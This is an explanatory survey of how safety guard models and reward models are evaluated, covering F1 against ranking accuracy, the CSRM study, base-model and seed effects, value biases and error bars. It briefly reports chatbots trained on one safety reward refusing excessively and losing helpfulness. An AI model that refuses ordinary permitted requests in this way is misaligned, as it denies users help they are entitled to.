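Guard models are usually compared by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe items that the model flags). F1 depends on the score threshold for flagging an item. AUPRC averages precision over all thresholds, so it depends only on how the model ranks all the items together. *Safety Reconstructed* reports both metrics, using a threshold of 0.5 for F1. On Safe-RLHF responses, Google's ShieldGemma 2B gets an AUPRC of 90.9 and an F1 of 26.2, while Llama Guard 3 gets 96.7 and 88.6. The gap is much larger in F1 than in AUPRC because ShieldGemma 2B rarely gives an unsafe response a probability above 0.5.

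*What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) is the most careful comparison of ordering and labelling, and it concerns images. It tested 14 open multimodal models, with 0.5 to 9.7 billion parameters, on six benchmarks. The main benchmark, MSSBench chat, has 600 pairs, each with one request and two scenes, one safe and one unsafe. For example, a user asks for the best camera settings for photographing moving trains, and the picture shows either a rail yard from above or the view from the track. The risk score is the log-odds of the model answering "UNSAFE" rather than "SAFE". Qwen3.5-2B gave "UNSAFE" a probability of 8.5% for the first scene and 26.9% for the second, so it ordered the scenes correctly but labelled both safe.

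Barrios and Barrios found the same pattern across the benchmark. These are the figures, in percent, for the two small models they examined most closely:

| MSSBench chat | Qwen3.5-2B | LFM2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 88.0 | 89.5 |
| AUROC | 85.9 | 86.0 |
| Scenes labelled correctly, best threshold | 79.0 | 79.1 |
| Scenes labelled correctly, default threshold | 69.8 | 72.8 |
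| Pairs with both scenes labelled correctly | 40.0 | 47.8 |

Part of the drop from 88% to 40% is arithmetic. Random scores would put half the pairs in the right order but, with a threshold at the median, would label both scenes correctly in only a quarter of them. Barrios and Barrios correct for this and show that the first row should be compared with the fourth. The gap between those rows is 18.2 points for Qwen3.5-2B and 16.7 for LFM2.5-VL-3B. On this benchmark, the gap is clearly above zero for 12 of the 14 models.

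The rows between them divide the gap into three parts. For Qwen3.5-2B, a better threshold accounts for 9.3 points, overlap between safe and unsafe scores, which no threshold can remove, for 6.9, and ordering that holds within pairs but not across them for 2.1. The 9.3 is slightly too high because the best threshold was fitted to the same scenes it was tested on. A threshold fitted on one half of the data and tested on the other closed 8.3 points of the gap for Qwen3.5-2B (45%) and 5.4 points for LFM2.5-VL-3B (32%).

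The two models have almost the same AUROC but make opposite mistakes. At the default threshold, Qwen3.5-2B flags 42% of the unsafe scenes and 3% of the safe ones, while LFM2.5-VL-3B flags 89% of the unsafe scenes and 44% of the safe ones. How well the default threshold works also depends on how the instruction is worded. Across four wordings of the same instruction, a better threshold would have closed between 1.5 and 10.3 points of Qwen3.5-2B's gap.

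A second benchmark, VSCBench, has three safe and three unsafe images for each of 250 requests, so it can be used to measure the effect of prompt shifts directly. Subtracting each request's average score from the scores of its six images raised the mean AUROC of the 14 models from 0.749 to 0.834. The same subtraction with images shuffled between requests raised it only to 0.765, so most of the gain comes from removing the request's own contribution to the score.

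These results only partly carry over to text rankers, because the models are general assistants and the pairs differ in the picture rather than in the response. MSSBench chat is also flawed because its unsafe images tend to be larger, so Barrios and Barrios padded all images to one size and scored them again. The gaps hardly changed (19.2 and 16.4 points). On a corrected set of 88 pairs, 13 of the 14 models still ordered better than they labelled, but the set is too small to confirm the threshold part for any of them.

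### Two responses on the same side of the line

Every pair in that study has one safe and one unsafe response. When both responses are unsafe, a classifier can label both correctly and still fail to rank them. Suppose one response insults a colleague and another explains how to poison him, and a classifier gives both a safety score of 0.01. It has correctly labeled both as unsafe, but the tied scores give no basis for preferring the insult.

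In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI graded the harm in unsafe responses as negligible, low, moderate or high, and found that a new training method made its models' remaining failures less severe. A classifier that only labels responses safe or unsafe would miss that improvement. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) trains guard models on ordered levels of risk. The largest, with eight billion parameters, picks the exact level 71.5% of the time and mostly confuses neighbouring levels. The paper therefore warns against reading much into very small differences in score.

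A classifier's pairwise accuracy therefore depends heavily on the share of mixed pairs in the test. A classifier that orders 90% of mixed pairs correctly and guesses on the rest scores 86% if nine pairs in ten are mixed, and 60% if only a quarter are.

### The Configurable Safety Reward Model study

*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, by a team from Johns Hopkins University and Meta, compares how the same guard models perform at labelling and at ranking. The paper's own model, CSRM, takes a written safety policy and the conversation as input and outputs the log-odds that the response is safe under that policy. A film studio and a language school can therefore use the same model with different policies.

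To teach CSRM degrees of severity, the team had a language model list subtypes of a harm category, such as severed limbs under "violence", and sort them from most to least severe. The model then wrote several versions of a rule for the category, each forbidding more subtypes than the last. The team kept two versions as an ordered pair only if a classifier confirmed the order on real conversations. They had to be 95% confident that more than 95% of the conversations that break the lenient rule also break the strict one. This takes at least 59 such conversations, even if every one breaks both rules. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the surviving pairs by hand and agreed with the intended order in 85%.

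Each test item in WildGuardMix-Aug and BeaverTails-Aug has one conversation and two policies, and the ranker should give the response a higher safety score under the lenient policy. Only the third test set, from Safe-RLHF, compares two responses.

| Model | F1, WildGuardMix | Pairs, WildGuardMix-Aug | Pairs, BeaverTails-Aug | Pairs, Safe-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.950 | 53.2% | 65.1% | 59.4% |
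| ShieldGemma (9B) | 0.951 | 58.0% | 64.0% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.912 | 59.8% | 60.5% | 64.2% |
| CSRM | 0.953 | 64.8% | 78.2% | 76.3% |
| CSRM without added categories | 0.953 | 65.7% | 76.2% | 76.6% |
| CSRM without added categories or severity pairs | 0.936 | 57.4% | 58.3% | 66.1% |

Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of 0.950 on WildGuardMix but correctly orders only 53.2% of the pairs derived from that dataset, barely better than chance. On Safe-RLHF, both guard models are about five points behind Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general chat model not trained as a safety classifier.

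The F1 of 0.950 needs checking, because other papers report much lower scores for the same model on WildGuardMix responses. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) and *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) both report 69.5 out of 100, and *RealGuard* (2026) reports 70.7. The first two probably took their scores from one source, since all the figures they share for this model match. For ShieldGemma 9B, *OpenGuardrails* reports 49.9, while the CSRM study reports 0.951.

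The most likely explanation is that the CSRM study counts "safe" as the positive class and the others count "unsafe". A classifier that catches 170 of the 285 unsafe responses and wrongly flags 30 of the 1,440 safe ones has an F1 of 0.70 for the unsafe class and 0.95 for the safe class. The study's main text doesn't name the positive class, and its remark that models which call too much unsafe have low precision suggests the opposite choice. But if "safe" is the positive class, a program that calls every response safe gets an F1 of 0.91, about the same as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In that case, the contrast between 0.950 and 53.2% is much weaker than it looks, because both figures are close to what a trivial method achieves.

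The two derived test sets also measure whether a classifier can follow a change of policy. Llama Guard 3 learned a fixed list of harm categories and adapts poorly to a rewritten policy. On DynaBench, a test of unusual custom policies, its F1 is 0.131, against 0.734 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A classifier with this weakness will do badly on pairs that differ only in the policy, however well it ranks responses.

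Only the Safe-RLHF column is relevant to this question. Two well-known guard models reach only 59% accuracy there, which is consistent with classifiers being less accurate when both responses have the same label. The study doesn't report mixed and same-label pairs separately, so its results can't confirm this.

CSRM's lead comes partly from its training data. It trained on policy pairs like those in the tests and on the training portion of Safe-RLHF, while the two guard models had no training on pairs in this study. Comparisons with versions of CSRM that have parts removed are more informative. Adding the severity pairs raises accuracy by 18 points on BeaverTails-Aug, 8 on WildGuardMix-Aug and 10.5 on Safe-RLHF. The Safe-RLHF gain is the most interesting because training on ordering policies seems to have improved the ordering of responses. The added categories, which are extra rules written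 to make a particular conversation safe or unsafe, change pairwise accuracy by at most two points. The team repeated CSRM's training on a second, smaller base model but reports only F1 and calibration for that version.

### Why confident classifiers produce near-ties

Guard models' very confident scores separate harmful responses poorly because of how classifiers learn. Suppose the insult has a safety log-odds of −8 and the poisoning advice −6, which wrongly ranks the poisoning advice as safer. Their probabilities of being "safe" are 0.0003 and 0.0025, which are nearly tied. The slope of the classification loss for the poisoning advice is only 0.0025, because the classifier already labels it correctly. A Bradley–Terry loss on the pair would have a slope of 0.88, about 350 times as large. Training on labels therefore does almost nothing to correct the order, and the remaining difference between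 the scores may depend on length or vocabulary.

A few words can also make a classifier's confidence jump. *Safety Reconstructed* revealed prompts to guard models a tenth at a time and found that the predicted probability of harm often rose from low to nearly certain when a phrase like "credit card details" appeared. If both responses in a pair contain such a phrase, both scores may end up at the same extreme.

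Using log-odds avoids ties from rounding, but it doesn't help if the classifier never learned to rank the responses. In the CSRM study, Llama Guard 3's average score gap on Safe-RLHF is 1.39. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the study seems to have used log-odds for every model, and rounding near 0 or 1 is unlikely to explain Llama Guard 3's 59.4% accuracy. Barrios and Barrios also used log-odds and found exact ties in at most 0.9% of any model's pairs on the four pairwise benchmarks they checked.

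### Calibration is a separate property

A classifier is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often it is right. For example, 90% of the responses it gives a 90% chance of being safe should be safe. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on classifying responses and found average ECEs between 11% and 28%, with Llama Guard 3 at 24%.

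Good calibration doesn't imply good ranking. In WildGuardMix, 83.5% of responses are safe, so a program that gave every response an 83.5% chance of being safe would be perfectly calibrated, but it could not rank any response above another. The usual methods for correcting calibration don't improve ranking either. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number, and the two other methods that Liu and colleagues tried amount to adding a constant to every log-odds score. Pairwise accuracy stays the same because none of the three methods affects which of two responses scores higher.

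The CSRM study measures calibration with a smoothed version of ECE. CSRM's error on BeaverTails is 0.017, against 0.119 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.092 for ShieldGemma. On WildGuardMix, ShieldGemma is slightly better calibrated than CSRM (0.042 against 0.047) but orders fewer of the derived pairs correctly. The team credits the severity pairs with most of the improvement in calibration, but in its own table the added categories usually help more. On BeaverTails, the severity pairs lower the error from 0.056 to 0.049, and the added categories lower it further to 0.017. On CoSApien, a test with custom policies, the severity pairs lower it from 0.141 to 0.123, and the added categories lower it to 0.076. The severity pairs help more only on WildGuardMix.

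For a ranker, it matters more whether a larger gap between two scores means a more reliable choice. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on users' reactions in real conversations, tests this on RM-Bench. The researchers used half the pairs to fit a curve that converts the score gap into the probability that the choice is correct. On the other half, the predicted probability differed from the actual accuracy by less than 3 points on average. A developer could use such a curve to set aside pairs whose scores are too close to rank reliably.

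### CSRM as a training reward

The team's main reason for wanting graded, calibrated scores is reinforcement learning, where a score that is nearly always 0 or 1 gives the chatbot little to learn from. To test this they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, an early chatbot with little safety training, under five custom policies. The reward was a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, and only the source of the safety score varied. They tried reward distillation, which fits the chatbot to score differences between stored responses, and REINFORCE++, which scores new responses as the chatbot produces them. Averaged over the five policies, the results were:

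| Source of the safety score | Safety, distillation | Helpfulness, distillation | Combined, distillation | Safety, REINFORCE++ | Helpfulness, REINFORCE++ | Combined, REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 4.83 | 3.31 | 0.73 | 4.44 | 3.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.87 | 4.12 | 3.51 | 0.90 | 3.61 | 3.28 |
| CSRM | 0.88 | 4.30 | 3.67 | 0.81 | 4.80 | 3.87 |

CSRM gives the best combined score for every policy under both methods, but not always the safest chatbot. Under REINFORCE++, training with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's scores produces safer chatbots than CSRM for all five policies, but they are much less helpful, which the team attributes to excessive refusal. The refusals that *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* warns of appeared in its own guard-only training run, which made the chatbot almost perfectly safe.

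Using Llama Guard 3 as the reward produced the least safe chatbot in all ten comparisons, although two of its REINFORCE++ rows are identical in every figure, which looks like a copying error. Each chatbot had to follow a custom policy, and Llama Guard 3 is largely insensitive to such policies, so it would have been a weak reward here even with perfectly graded scores. Saturated scores may therefore explain little of its poor result.

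## How much does the base model change the accuracy?

The rankers compared so far differ in base model, training data and training method, so we can't tell from their scores how much each contributes. To isolate the effect of the base model, Ahrabian and colleagues trained 40 base models on the same data. They suspected that developers were neglecting alternatives to Llama 3, because more than half of the top 30 rankers on RewardBench in December 2024 started from a Llama 3 model.

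### Forty base models on one small dataset

The team trained each base model on HelpSteer2, a small dataset in which annotators rate single responses for qualities such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. They used the usual Bradley–Terry loss on a version of the data arranged as preference pairs, and separately used regression, which teaches the model to predict the ratings themselves. To turn several predicted ratings into one score, they searched for the weights that ordered the most validation pairs correctly. They tried ten learning rates (the size of each training step) for every base model with each method.

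The reported gain over the usual Llama base model is up to 14%, measured in percentage points of the overall RewardBench score. This comes from comparing the best model in each of three size groups with the Llama model in that group. Among models under three billion parameters, with Bradley–Terry training, Gemma 2 2B scores 69.9 and Llama 3.2 1B scores 55.6. But Gemma has 2.6 billion parameters and Llama only 1.2 billion, so size may explain part of the gap. Qwen2.5 1.5B, which is much closer in size to the Llama model, beats it by 11 points. The smallest gain is 3 points, for the best alternative among models of three to six billion parameters with regression training.

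A better overall score doesn't always mean a better Safety score. After regression training, Qwen2.5 3B has the highest overall score in that middle group, but Llama 3.2 3B has the highest Safety score, 87.7% against Qwen's 82.0%.

The training method affects accuracy even more. Falcon3 7B has the highest Safety score of all 40 models after regression training (89.7%) but nearly the lowest after Bradley–Terry training (50.5%). Llama 3.2 3B scores 87.7% and 50.8%, respectively. Across all 40 models, the rank correlation between the two sets of Safety scores, calculated from the published tables, is only 0.09. A base model's rank under one method therefore barely predicts its rank under the other, although the underlying responses are the same.

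Some of the Bradley–Terry runs probably failed. Ahrabian and colleagues report much more overfitting and instability with that method, and only eight of their 40 Bradley–Terry rankers score above 66% on RewardBench Safety, the accuracy a ranker would get by always preferring the refusal. After regression training, 33 of the 40 do. The regression scores are therefore the better guide to what a base model can contribute, but regression is a less common way to build rankers.

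### Predicting the best base model

Training 40 rankers took about 4,500 GPU-hours, so the team also tested whether ordinary benchmark scores could predict reward-model performance. Many of the 33 benchmarks correlated with it at 0.8 or above. The best predictor was ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, using examples people wrote to fool language models.

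These correlations are less useful than they look because the models vary widely in size. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so a high correlation is easy to get. Choosing among the leading models is much harder. The team counted how many of the best base models are also among a benchmark's top scorers and found little overlap.

Combining several measures worked better than using a single benchmark. The team's final formula used five inputs: two programming tests, a test of instruction-following, a test involving toxic text (ToxiGen) and the number of parameters. On average, its lists of the top five to ten models overlapped with the true lists 18% more than the best single benchmark's lists did. However, the team measured this overlap on the same 40 models it had used to fit the formula, which inflates the result. Adding estimates of what text each model had seen in pretraining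 cut the average error from 3.2 points to 1.7. After regression training, each of the five best base models is within 1.6 points of the next, so even the improved formula could easily misorder them.

### Where safety ranking comes from

The most informative comparison involves several versions of one model. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B both as a plain text predictor and as an instruction-tuned assistant. The Allen Institute for AI built its own assistant, Tülu 3, from the plain version and published a copy after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to imitate example answers, preference tuning then used direct preference optimization, and a last stage of reinforcement learning used tasks whose answers a program can check. Malik and colleagues later trained rankers from the same models for RewardBench 2, with far more data. These are the Safety scores:

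| Base model | RewardBench, regression | RewardBench, Bradley–Terry | RewardBench 2, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain | 64.7 | – | 82.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 84.6 | 69.5 | 89.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | 84.9 | 59.9 | 89.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after preference tuning | 82.3 | 58.5 | 86.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 83.5 | 58.2 | 86.4 |

(The first two columns are from Ahrabian and colleagues, the third from Malik and colleagues. Chance is 50% on RewardBench and 25% on RewardBench 2.)

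In the first column, the ranker built on the plain model is slightly less accurate than a rule of always preferring the refusal. Supervised fine-tuning of the base model adds 20 points, which Ahrabian and colleagues report as a 31.2% gain because they measure it relative to the plain model's 64.7%. Meta's own tuning adds about as much, as does a third developer's tuning in Hermes 3, which scores 83.8%. All these rankers learned from the same ratings of qualities such as correctness and coherence, so the extra accuracy must come from something the base model had already learned.

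The plain model's ranker falls behind the fine-tuned one on RewardBench's Safety section and on its deliberately tricky chat pairs, where it gets 53.7% against 70.8%. A likely explanation is that supervised fine-tuning teaches a model which requests to refuse and what a good answer looks like, and the ranker picks up those distinctions from the model's hidden states. Accuracy improves almost as much on the tricky pairs as on Safety, so the ranker gets more than knowledge about safety from the base model. It is less likely that the plain model couldn't read the test items because it had never seen text laid out as a conversation, given that its ranker gets 93.9% on ordinary chat pairs, only 1.4 points behind the fine-tuned one.

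Even with a good base model, the ranker's accuracy depends on how well its training extracts the information in the hidden states. The fine-tuned Tülu model produces a ranker with 59.9% accuracy when trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, 25 points lower than with regression.

A large set of preference pairs seems able to teach a ranker most of what it would otherwise get from its base model, so instruction tuning is not the only possible source of that ability. Malik and colleagues used up to 350,000 pairs, and their plain Llama model reached 82.7% on RewardBench 2, 7 points behind the Instruct version. For Qwen2.5 7B, the plain model scored higher, with 83.1% against 79.8% for the Instruct version. The two benchmarks differ too much for an exact comparison.

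Both teams in the table also found lower Safety scores after preference tuning than before, which seems to show that the tuning does harm. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that the later training stages focus on alignment with human preferences and slightly damage other abilities. That is an odd explanation for a fall in Safety, because such alignment is partly meant to improve safety. The fall is also small, at 2.6 points or about 19 of RewardBench's 740 Safety pairs, and in Malik and colleagues' experiments it depends on the ranker's training data.

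### The training runs for RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues trained about 120 rankers with the Bradley–Terry loss. They varied the base model, the learning rate, the number of epochs (passes through the training data) and the data itself. One data mix, from the Tülu project, has 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o labelled. The other, from the developer Skywork, has 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. The Safety scores of the best run for each combination were:

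| Base model | Tülu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | 81.1 | 88.0 | 89.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after preference tuning | 81.3 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 81.8 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 78.4 | 83.6 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 86.7 | 92.0 | 89.6 |
| Tülu 3 70B, after supervised fine-tuning | 83.1 | – | 86.9 |
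| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | – | – | 88.4 |

Skywork's data gives better Safety scores than Tülu's for all five smaller base models, by 5 to 9 points, with less than a third as many pairs. Using both mixes raises the overall score for every base model, but for four of the five it lowers Safety by 2 to 4 points compared with Skywork's data alone. The advantage of Skywork's data may not carry over to other tests. Its developers chose the pairs to produce rankers that score well on benchmarks, and data that taught rankers to favor refusals in general would raise scores on RewardBench 2's Safety items, where a refusal is always the correct choice.

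When trained on the same data, the smaller base models differ by 8 to 10 points, about as much as the two data mixes do. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores highest with either mix alone, and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct always scores lowest. Preference tuning appears to hurt accuracy only in the last column. With Tülu's data, the scores before and after preference tuning are nearly the same, and with Skywork's data, the preference-tuned model scores 2.4 points higher.

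A larger base model didn't improve accuracy on Safety. The ranker trained from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scores 3 points higher overall than the one from the 8-billion-parameter model, but 1 point lower on Safety. However, the team trained only five rankers of the larger size, so there were fewer chances for one of them to score high by luck.

That problem affects the whole table, because each row shows the best of several runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of two runs will on average be about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of nine about 1.5. Most of the early experiments used Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning, so that base model had the most runs. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct still beats it overall with fewer runs, which makes Llama's lead more convincing.

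The team also seems to have picked the best run by its overall score, which can badly distort the Safety column. For Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with Tülu's data, the run in the table trained for two epochs and scored 63.7 overall and 78.4 on Safety. A one-epoch run with the same learning rate scored 63.4 overall and 88.0 on Safety. If the table had used that run, Qwen would have appeared 1 point ahead of Llama on Safety instead of 8 points behind, with an overall score only 0.3 points lower.

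The published results for different numbers of epochs show how much such settings matter. These are Safety scores for rankers trained from Tülu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning, on Tülu's data:

| Learning rate | One epoch | Two epochs | Three epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 76.7 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| 0.000003 | 78.7 | 81.1 | 80.2 |
| 0.00002 | 75.3 | 68.4 | 64.9 |

More epochs raise accuracy when the step size is small and lower it when the step size is large. With one base model and one dataset, accuracy varies by 17 points across settings, which is more than the difference between any two base models in the previous table. Poor settings can easily make a good base model look bad, so a comparison of base models needs a separate search for the best settings for each one.

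Malik and colleagues found a subtler influence of the base model when they had rankers score responses from eight chat models to 977 prompts. Rankers built on Llama, Qwen and Tülu each placed responses from their own base model, or its close relatives, somewhat higher than the other rankers did. This could affect a benchmark whose right and wrong responses come from different models. RM-Bench's harmful answers, for instance, come from a Llama model, which may put rankers built on Llama at a slight disadvantage. RewardBench 2 avoids most of this problem by taking its Safety responses from a dozen models. (The base model also matters when a ranker serves to train a chatbot, which tends to go better if the two share a lineage.)

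### Same data, different values

Two rankers can score about the same on a benchmark and still rank the same answers differently. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard on the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2. Of two rankers trained by the same developer, the one built on Gemma 2B gave its top score to "LOVE" and the one built on Llama 3B to "freedom".

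The team also had the ten models rank more than 7,000 people, things and concepts from Wikipedia. Agreement between two models, measured by Kendall's $\tau$, averaged 0.55. This measure is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.55 means they agree on $(1+0.55)/2$, or about 78%, of pairs. The top item was "Unconditional love" for five models, "Sports bra" for one, and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for ArmoRM.

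These differences may not come from the base model, because the ten models also differed in their training data and methods. When the team tried to explain which models resembled each other on the one-word question, position on the RewardBench leaderboard mattered far more than the base model, which added only a little.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, removed those differences by training their own rankers. Before that, they repeated the test on the ten public models, using 54 versions of the question and two lists of words from psychology. Agency words concern individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", and communion words concern relationships, such as "love" and "friendship". When the question asked for the greatest thing, the Llama rankers placed agency words higher than the Gemma rankers did, and the Gemma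 rankers placed communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing.

The same leanings appear in the base models before any reward training. If $p$ is the probability that Gemma gives to a word as its answer and $q$ the probability that Llama gives to it, the team's measure of the difference is

$$\frac{p+q}{2}\,\big(\log q - \log p\big).$$

The first factor keeps words that neither model would ever produce from dominating the result. The second is the log-ratio that direct preference optimization uses to compute its scores, here with Gemma as the reference model. In the comparison between the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, "Freedom" has the highest value of all 85,517 shared tokens and "Love" has the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also ranked above "Love" in all 21 comparisons between larger and smaller members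 of the two model families.

The team then trained rankers from these two models with identical data and settings. With Skywork's 77,000 pairs, the gap between them narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. They also trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second source, and the gap closed only at the largest size. For rankers built on Qwen2.5 3B, which favours communion words even more than Gemma does, the gap remained at every size.

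The figure of about 100,000 pairs is rough. It rests on a single dataset size and, as far as the paper reports, one training run per base model, and the team tracked the gap with only one version of the question. They also didn't measure accuracy on safety pairs. A preference for freedom over love isn't a safety failing, but it could decide which of two safe responses a ranker ranks higher. If someone writes that they are unhappy in their marriage, one reply might stress their independence and another the relationship. Two rankers could choose differently between these replies and still agree whenever they compare a refusal with a harmful answer.

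### Equal accuracy, different choices

Accuracy puts only a loose limit on how much two rankers can disagree. On a given preference pair they disagree when exactly one of them is right. If both have accuracy $a$, and $b$ is the share of pairs that both get right, the share on which they disagree is

$$d = 2(a - b) \;\leq\; 2(1-a).$$

Two rankers with 90% accuracy can disagree on between 0% and 20% of the test pairs, and will disagree on 18% if their errors are independent. Two rankers with 70% accuracy can disagree on up to 60%. Test accuracy doesn't limit how often two rankers disagree on responses unlike those in the test.

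Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much rankers diverge when only the random choices in their training differ. A number called the seed fixes these choices, which include a model's starting weights and which text it sees. At each of three model sizes, the team pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, from scratch with different seeds. For each task, they fine-tuned every copy into a reward model five times, which gave 25 rankers per task and size. Two tasks used preference pairs, one on summaries of Reddit posts and the other on the helpfulness half of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. In the third, the models learned to judge whether a text supports a statement.

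The 25 rankers had similar accuracies, with a standard deviation between 0.3 and 1.2 points in all nine combinations of task and size. On the helpfulness data, for example, the largest models averaged 69.2% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Yet in best-of-16 on the two preference tasks, two rankers from different pretraining seeds chose different responses more than half the time. Best-of-16 is sensitive to disagreement because the second ranker makes a different choice if it reverses any one of the 15 comparisons between the first ranker's choice and the other responses.

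Rankers with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than those that shared one, so the base model affects a ranker even when the design and source of text stay the same. The differences between seeds have no particular direction, whereas Christian and colleagues found that Llama and Gemma models lean in opposite directions consistently across versions and sizes.

### Are the differences larger than chance?

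A difference between two base models means little if retraining the same one would change the score by as much. Ahrabian and colleagues don't mention repeating any runs with new seeds. If their Safety scores vary as much as those of the most variable T5 ranker, which had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 1.2 \approx 1.7$ points. Differences of up to about 3.4 points, or two standard deviations, could then be due to chance. That includes the 2.6-point fall after preference tuning, but the 20-point gain from supervised fine-tuning is far larger.

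The T5 figures may be too low for this purpose, because they come from test pairs that resemble the training data. Malik and colleagues' results allow a rough check on RewardBench 2, since they include two pairs of rankers that have identical printed settings and presumably differ only in their seeds. The overall scores are 60.0 and 59.1 in one pair and 72.9 and 71.9 in the other, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.67 points. The overall score is an average of six parts of the benchmark, so the individual parts should vary more. If they vary equally and independently, each has a standard deviation of about $0.67 \times \sqrt{6} \approx 1.6$ points, and a difference of up to 4.7 points between two Safety scores could be chance. Two pairs of runs are too few for a reliable estimate, and Safety may vary less than this because it is one of the larger parts.

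Other work also suggests that the seed matters. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a 2026 paper on fine-tuning chat models rather than rankers, reports that results varied between training runs by about twice the error bar researchers usually quote. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) found less variation, a standard deviation of 0.35 points in the overall RewardBench 2 score over five repetitions, but its method trains no weights and only rewrites the criteria that a fixed chat model applies. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) makes a better comparison by training each kind of ranker three times from Gemma 2 9B, and its new method's gains on a robustness test were typically several standard deviations.

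By the 4.7-point yardstick, the 7-point difference between plain Llama and Llama Instruct on RewardBench 2 is probably real. The advantage of Skywork's data is probably real too, since it exceeds 5 points for all five base models. The 3.8-point drop after preference tuning and plain Qwen's 3.3-point lead over Qwen Instruct could both be chance. The seed alone can't explain Llama Instruct's lead of 8 to 10 points over Qwen Instruct, but with Tülu's data, training for a different number of epochs would have erased it. The number of test pairs needed to detect such differences is a separate question, because even a perfectly repeatable ranker would score differently on a different sample of pairs.

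## How many test pairs does a comparison need?

A ranker that orders 405 of 450 test pairs correctly has an accuracy of 90% on those pairs. The same ranker would probably get a slightly different score on another 450 pairs collected in the same way. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. The score is an estimate of the ranker's true accuracy, which is its accuracy on the whole pool. The pool holds only items of the kind in the test, so the score's margin of error doesn't cover other kinds. For instance, sampling error explains little of ArmoRM's 24-point drop between RewardBench and RMB.

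### The margin of error

For an observed accuracy $\hat p$ on $n$ independent pairs, the standard error and the usual 95% interval are

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}, \qquad \hat p \pm 1.96 \times \text{SE}.$$

For 405 correct out of 450, the standard error is 1.4 points, so the 95% interval extends 2.8 points either way. The 95% means that if many people each drew their own test set and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true accuracy. The share that actually contain it is called the coverage.

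Coverage falls short when the sample is small or the score is close to 100%. For example, a ranker with a true accuracy of 98% has a 36% chance of getting all 50 pairs right in a 50-pair test. The formula then gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. Across all possible scores, the interval contains the true 98% only 64% of the time. The formula estimates the spread from the score itself, so a lucky score also makes the interval too narrow. It also assumes a symmetrical bell curve, which is a poor fit near 100% because scores can't go any higher.

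Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 items for models whose true accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%. With 100 items, the simple 95% intervals had a coverage of 92.5%, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. The Wilson method tries every possible true accuracy $p$, computes the standard error from $p$ instead of from the score, and keeps the values of $p$ that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the score. With $z = 1.96$, the result is

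$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 50 right out of 50 this gives 92.9% to 100%, and for the ranker with 98% accuracy the coverage rises from 64% to 92%. These are the two intervals for an observed accuracy of 90%:

| Test pairs | Simple margin | Simple interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±8.3 | 81.7–98.3 | 78.6–95.7 |
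| 150 | ±4.8 | 85.2–94.8 | 84.2–93.8 |
| 450 | ±2.8 | 87.2–92.8 | 86.9–92.4 |
| 740 | ±2.2 | 87.8–92.2 | 87.6–92.0 |

The choice of formula hardly matters for a set as large as RewardBench 2's Safety part (450 items) or RewardBench's Safety section (740 pairs), but it matters more for the subsets of 100 pairs.

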